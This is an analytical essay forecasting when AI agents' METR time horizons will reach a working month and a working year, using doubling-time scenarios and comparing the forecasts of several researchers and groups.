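*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information on METR's November update. It says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The example therefore assumes a horizon of 40 hours in late November 2026. A range of 20 to 80 hours is a reasonable allowance for error, because the figure is second-hand and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their update that these capabilities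 are getting harder to measure. The frontier may also have advanced since GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

The success rate matters as much as the starting point. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it was on average in METR's earlier data, it is now eight hours. Agents would then need 2.3 more doublings to do a month's work at an 80% success rate than at 50%. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 16 months instead of seven.

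### Deciding which obstacles apply

For checkable software tasks, dependence on other people hardly matters, and running costs affect how widely companies use agents more than what agents can do. A lack of on-the-job learning might lengthen the forecast by as much as two doublings, or seven months at the current pace. Anything that already held agents back between 2024 and 2026 is part of the measured trend, so it should lengthen the forecast only if it gets worse as tasks get longer.

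The remaining obstacles overlap, which makes it easy to count one twice. Earlier calculations gave a doubling time of six months if training budgets limit growth and nine months if spending on human records does. A forecaster should use the longer of the two, nine months, rather than multiply the slowdowns to get 15 months, because solving one problem helps greatly with the other. A developer who can check long outputs well can let agents practise on generated tasks, and so needs fewer human records. A record of a finished project, in turn, gives the grader a reference solution. The end of cheap RL growth isn't a separate obstacle either, because it results from the same limit on training budgets.

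Slower growth in computing power would affect all of these at once. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which investment in computation also drives better algorithms. Since horizons and compute had both grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derived that the two growth rates must be proportional. If compute growth fell from fourfold a year to twofold, a horizon doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months. Newer evidence weakens the model's premise, because horizon growth sped up after 2024 without a matching increase in compute growth. The model is still a good reason to include a slower path in the forecast.

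### Dates for a working month and a working year

The number of doublings needed is

n = log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

From 40 hours, a working month is 2.1 doublings away and a working year is 5.6. The table compares the current pace with a return to the seven-month doubling time that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, and with a gradual slowdown:

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
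|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months throughout | 7 months (mid-2027) | 20 months (mid-2028) |
| 7 months throughout | 14 months (early 2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |
| 3.6 months at first, then half as long again each time | 10 months (autumn 2027) | 65 months (spring 2032) |

In the last row, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, starting with 3.6 months, then 5.4, then 8.1. Agents reach a time horizon of one working month soon after the second doubling, before the slowdown has had much effect. They reach one working year late in the sixth doubling, which takes 27 months. The gradual slowdown therefore delays month-long tasks by less than three months and year-long tasks by nearly four years.

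Growth could also speed up. If each doubling took two-thirds as long as the last, agents' time horizons would reach a working month after six months and a working year after ten months. This too would barely change the date when agents reach month-long tasks.

An error in the starting horizon matters little if the pace holds, since starting from 20 or 80 hours moves both dates by only 3.6 months. With the gradual slowdown, however, year-long tasks could be 41 to 101 months away, depending on which of those horizons is the starting point.

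Suppose a forecaster gives each path in the table a one-third chance, and gives the current horizon a 50% chance of being 40 hours and a 25% chance each of being 20 or 80 hours. The probability that agents reach a horizon of one working month by the end of 2027 is then 67%. For a working year, it is 33% by the end of 2028 and 75% by the end of 2030. The equal weights are only placeholders, and the forecast depends on them. The 33%, for example, is the weight on the current pace continuing, because neither slower path reaches a working year by the end of 2028.

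### Measurements that would change the estimate

METR's next few measurements will do little to show which path is right. In May 2027 the horizon would be about 127 hours at the current pace, 109 with the gradual slowdown and 72 with a seven-month doubling time. METR's usual error bars would cover all three. By November 2027 the figures would be about 400, 210 and 130 hours, so a result near 400 would be strong evidence against a return to a seven-month doubling time but only moderate evidence against a gradual slowdown. To measure such a horizon, METR would need tasks that take people well over 400 hours, and having one person do even a 400-hour task would cost $40,000 at $100 an hour.

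Other evidence could come sooner. A rising share of failures from project-level mistakes would favour the gradual slowdown, even if the horizon were still on trend. So would slower growth in training budgets. If experienced agents did no better than fresh copies late in a project, while people did much better, a forecaster should add doublings for on-the-job learning.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

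Forecasts for 2026 that assumed a slower pace have mostly been too low. On 14 January, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she went a little higher because growth might have sped up.

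She withdrew the forecast within weeks, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, after METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, close to the 115 hours or so that an 89-day doubling time gives.

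The January median was too low, since the reported working-week horizon already matches her 80th percentile. It is too early to judge the revised guess, which may turn out slightly high. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours in September and horizons double every 3.6 months, a model released at the end of December would have a horizon of about 85 hours.

Cotra also suggested that time horizons might stop limiting many software projects once they reach around 80 hours, because month-long projects split into parts more easily than day-long ones. She doubts that splitting would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. Even so, at the current pace agents would reach two-month tasks in 11 months and six-month tasks in 17, so good splitting could let them complete six-month projects half a year sooner.

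The February 2026 forecast described earlier was that growth would start slowing in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. It has been wrong so far about 2026 but could still be right about 2027. Its author allowed that AI might speed up research enough to prevent a slowdown, but expected AI to double the pace of research inside companies only once horizons reached about six months. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI nearly doubled the pace of research there when horizons were closer to a week.

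Toby Ord's forecast can't be checked yet, because in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought METR's horizons might keep rising for a while because developers were spending more on running models, and that new computing capacity and better engineering could also help. In February he added that RL mainly improves skills that can be checked automatically and that developers care enough about to train. He still held the underlying argument in August, when *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview, listed the assumption that inputs will keep growing at the same rate as one of 14 common forecasting mistakes.

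The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts later and then earlier. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. About three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, made only small changes. In November the group's members shifted their forecasts much further towards early dates.

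Expectations of very fast growth have failed too. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, revisited arguments he had found fairly convincing, which could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. His forecast for 2026 was then too low. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

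### Forecasters who expect no slowdown in 2027

Many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's Anthropic report. According to Zvi, the AI Futures forecasters now all expect that an AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland's median estimate moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the one that happened at only about 4%. The forecasters' main reason for shortening their timelines is that AI already seems to be speeding up its own development, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

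Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the acceleration might compound. Models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms, so doubling overall progress through research alone requires finding better algorithms two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, this takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so she puts the current speedup in labour at perhaps tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported. Better models should increase this speedup further, and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

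This works only if AI's help grows faster than the problems get harder. Her own reasoning implies that this help has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace.

Another reason for optimism is that pretraining seems to be improving again. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, discusses OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict unseen text. The models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. If the improvement is real, developers found a new source of growth about when cheap RL growth was running out. But Ord suspects that this pattern comes from how OpenAI measured prediction, and OpenAI admits that it tested on little text.

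Zvi thinks the chance that an AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are now overreacting. Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who, like Tadepalli, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

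These forecasts are about automating research, so they don't translate directly into time horizons. At the current pace, the 50% horizon would be about 520 hours at the end of 2027, or roughly three working months. For AI to take over research that year, the horizon would have to grow faster than this, or research would have to be divisible into pieces of a few months each.

The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody slows development on purpose. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. A six-month halt would delay both dates in the table by about six months, but it would not support any of the technical arguments that time-horizon growth will slow.

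### Mistakes in applying the arguments

Forecasters should estimate how long each obstacle will last, but they often treat one as permanent because nobody has solved it yet. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that developers have twice found a new way to scale and may do so again. It also estimates that without another such discovery, better algorithms (threefold a year) and hardware (1.4-fold) would still multiply effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. If an obstacle holds growth back for a year and developers then remove it, agents reach a time horizon of one working year much sooner than on the gradual path in the table.

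The failure of past slowdown forecasts doesn't prove that growth won't slow. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that growth will first slow in 2026, a 30% chance that it will first slow in 2027, and a 40% chance that it won't slow in either year. If 2026 passes without a slowdown, the chance of no slowdown in either year rises to 57%, but the chance of a slowdown in 2027 also rises, to 43%. The failed forecasts are evidence against an early slowdown, but much weaker evidence against limits that only matter on longer tasks or after training budgets stop growing so fast.

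Results from checkable software don't apply to all work. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. OpenAI found wide differences even among its own researchers' tasks. If the penalty for messy work that METR measured in 2025 still applies, a month-long project as messy as writing a research paper would require three to six more doublings than a tidy project of the same length. From the same 40-hour start, agents would be able to do the messy project in 18 to 29 months at the current pace, or in 35 to 56 months with a seven-month doubling time.
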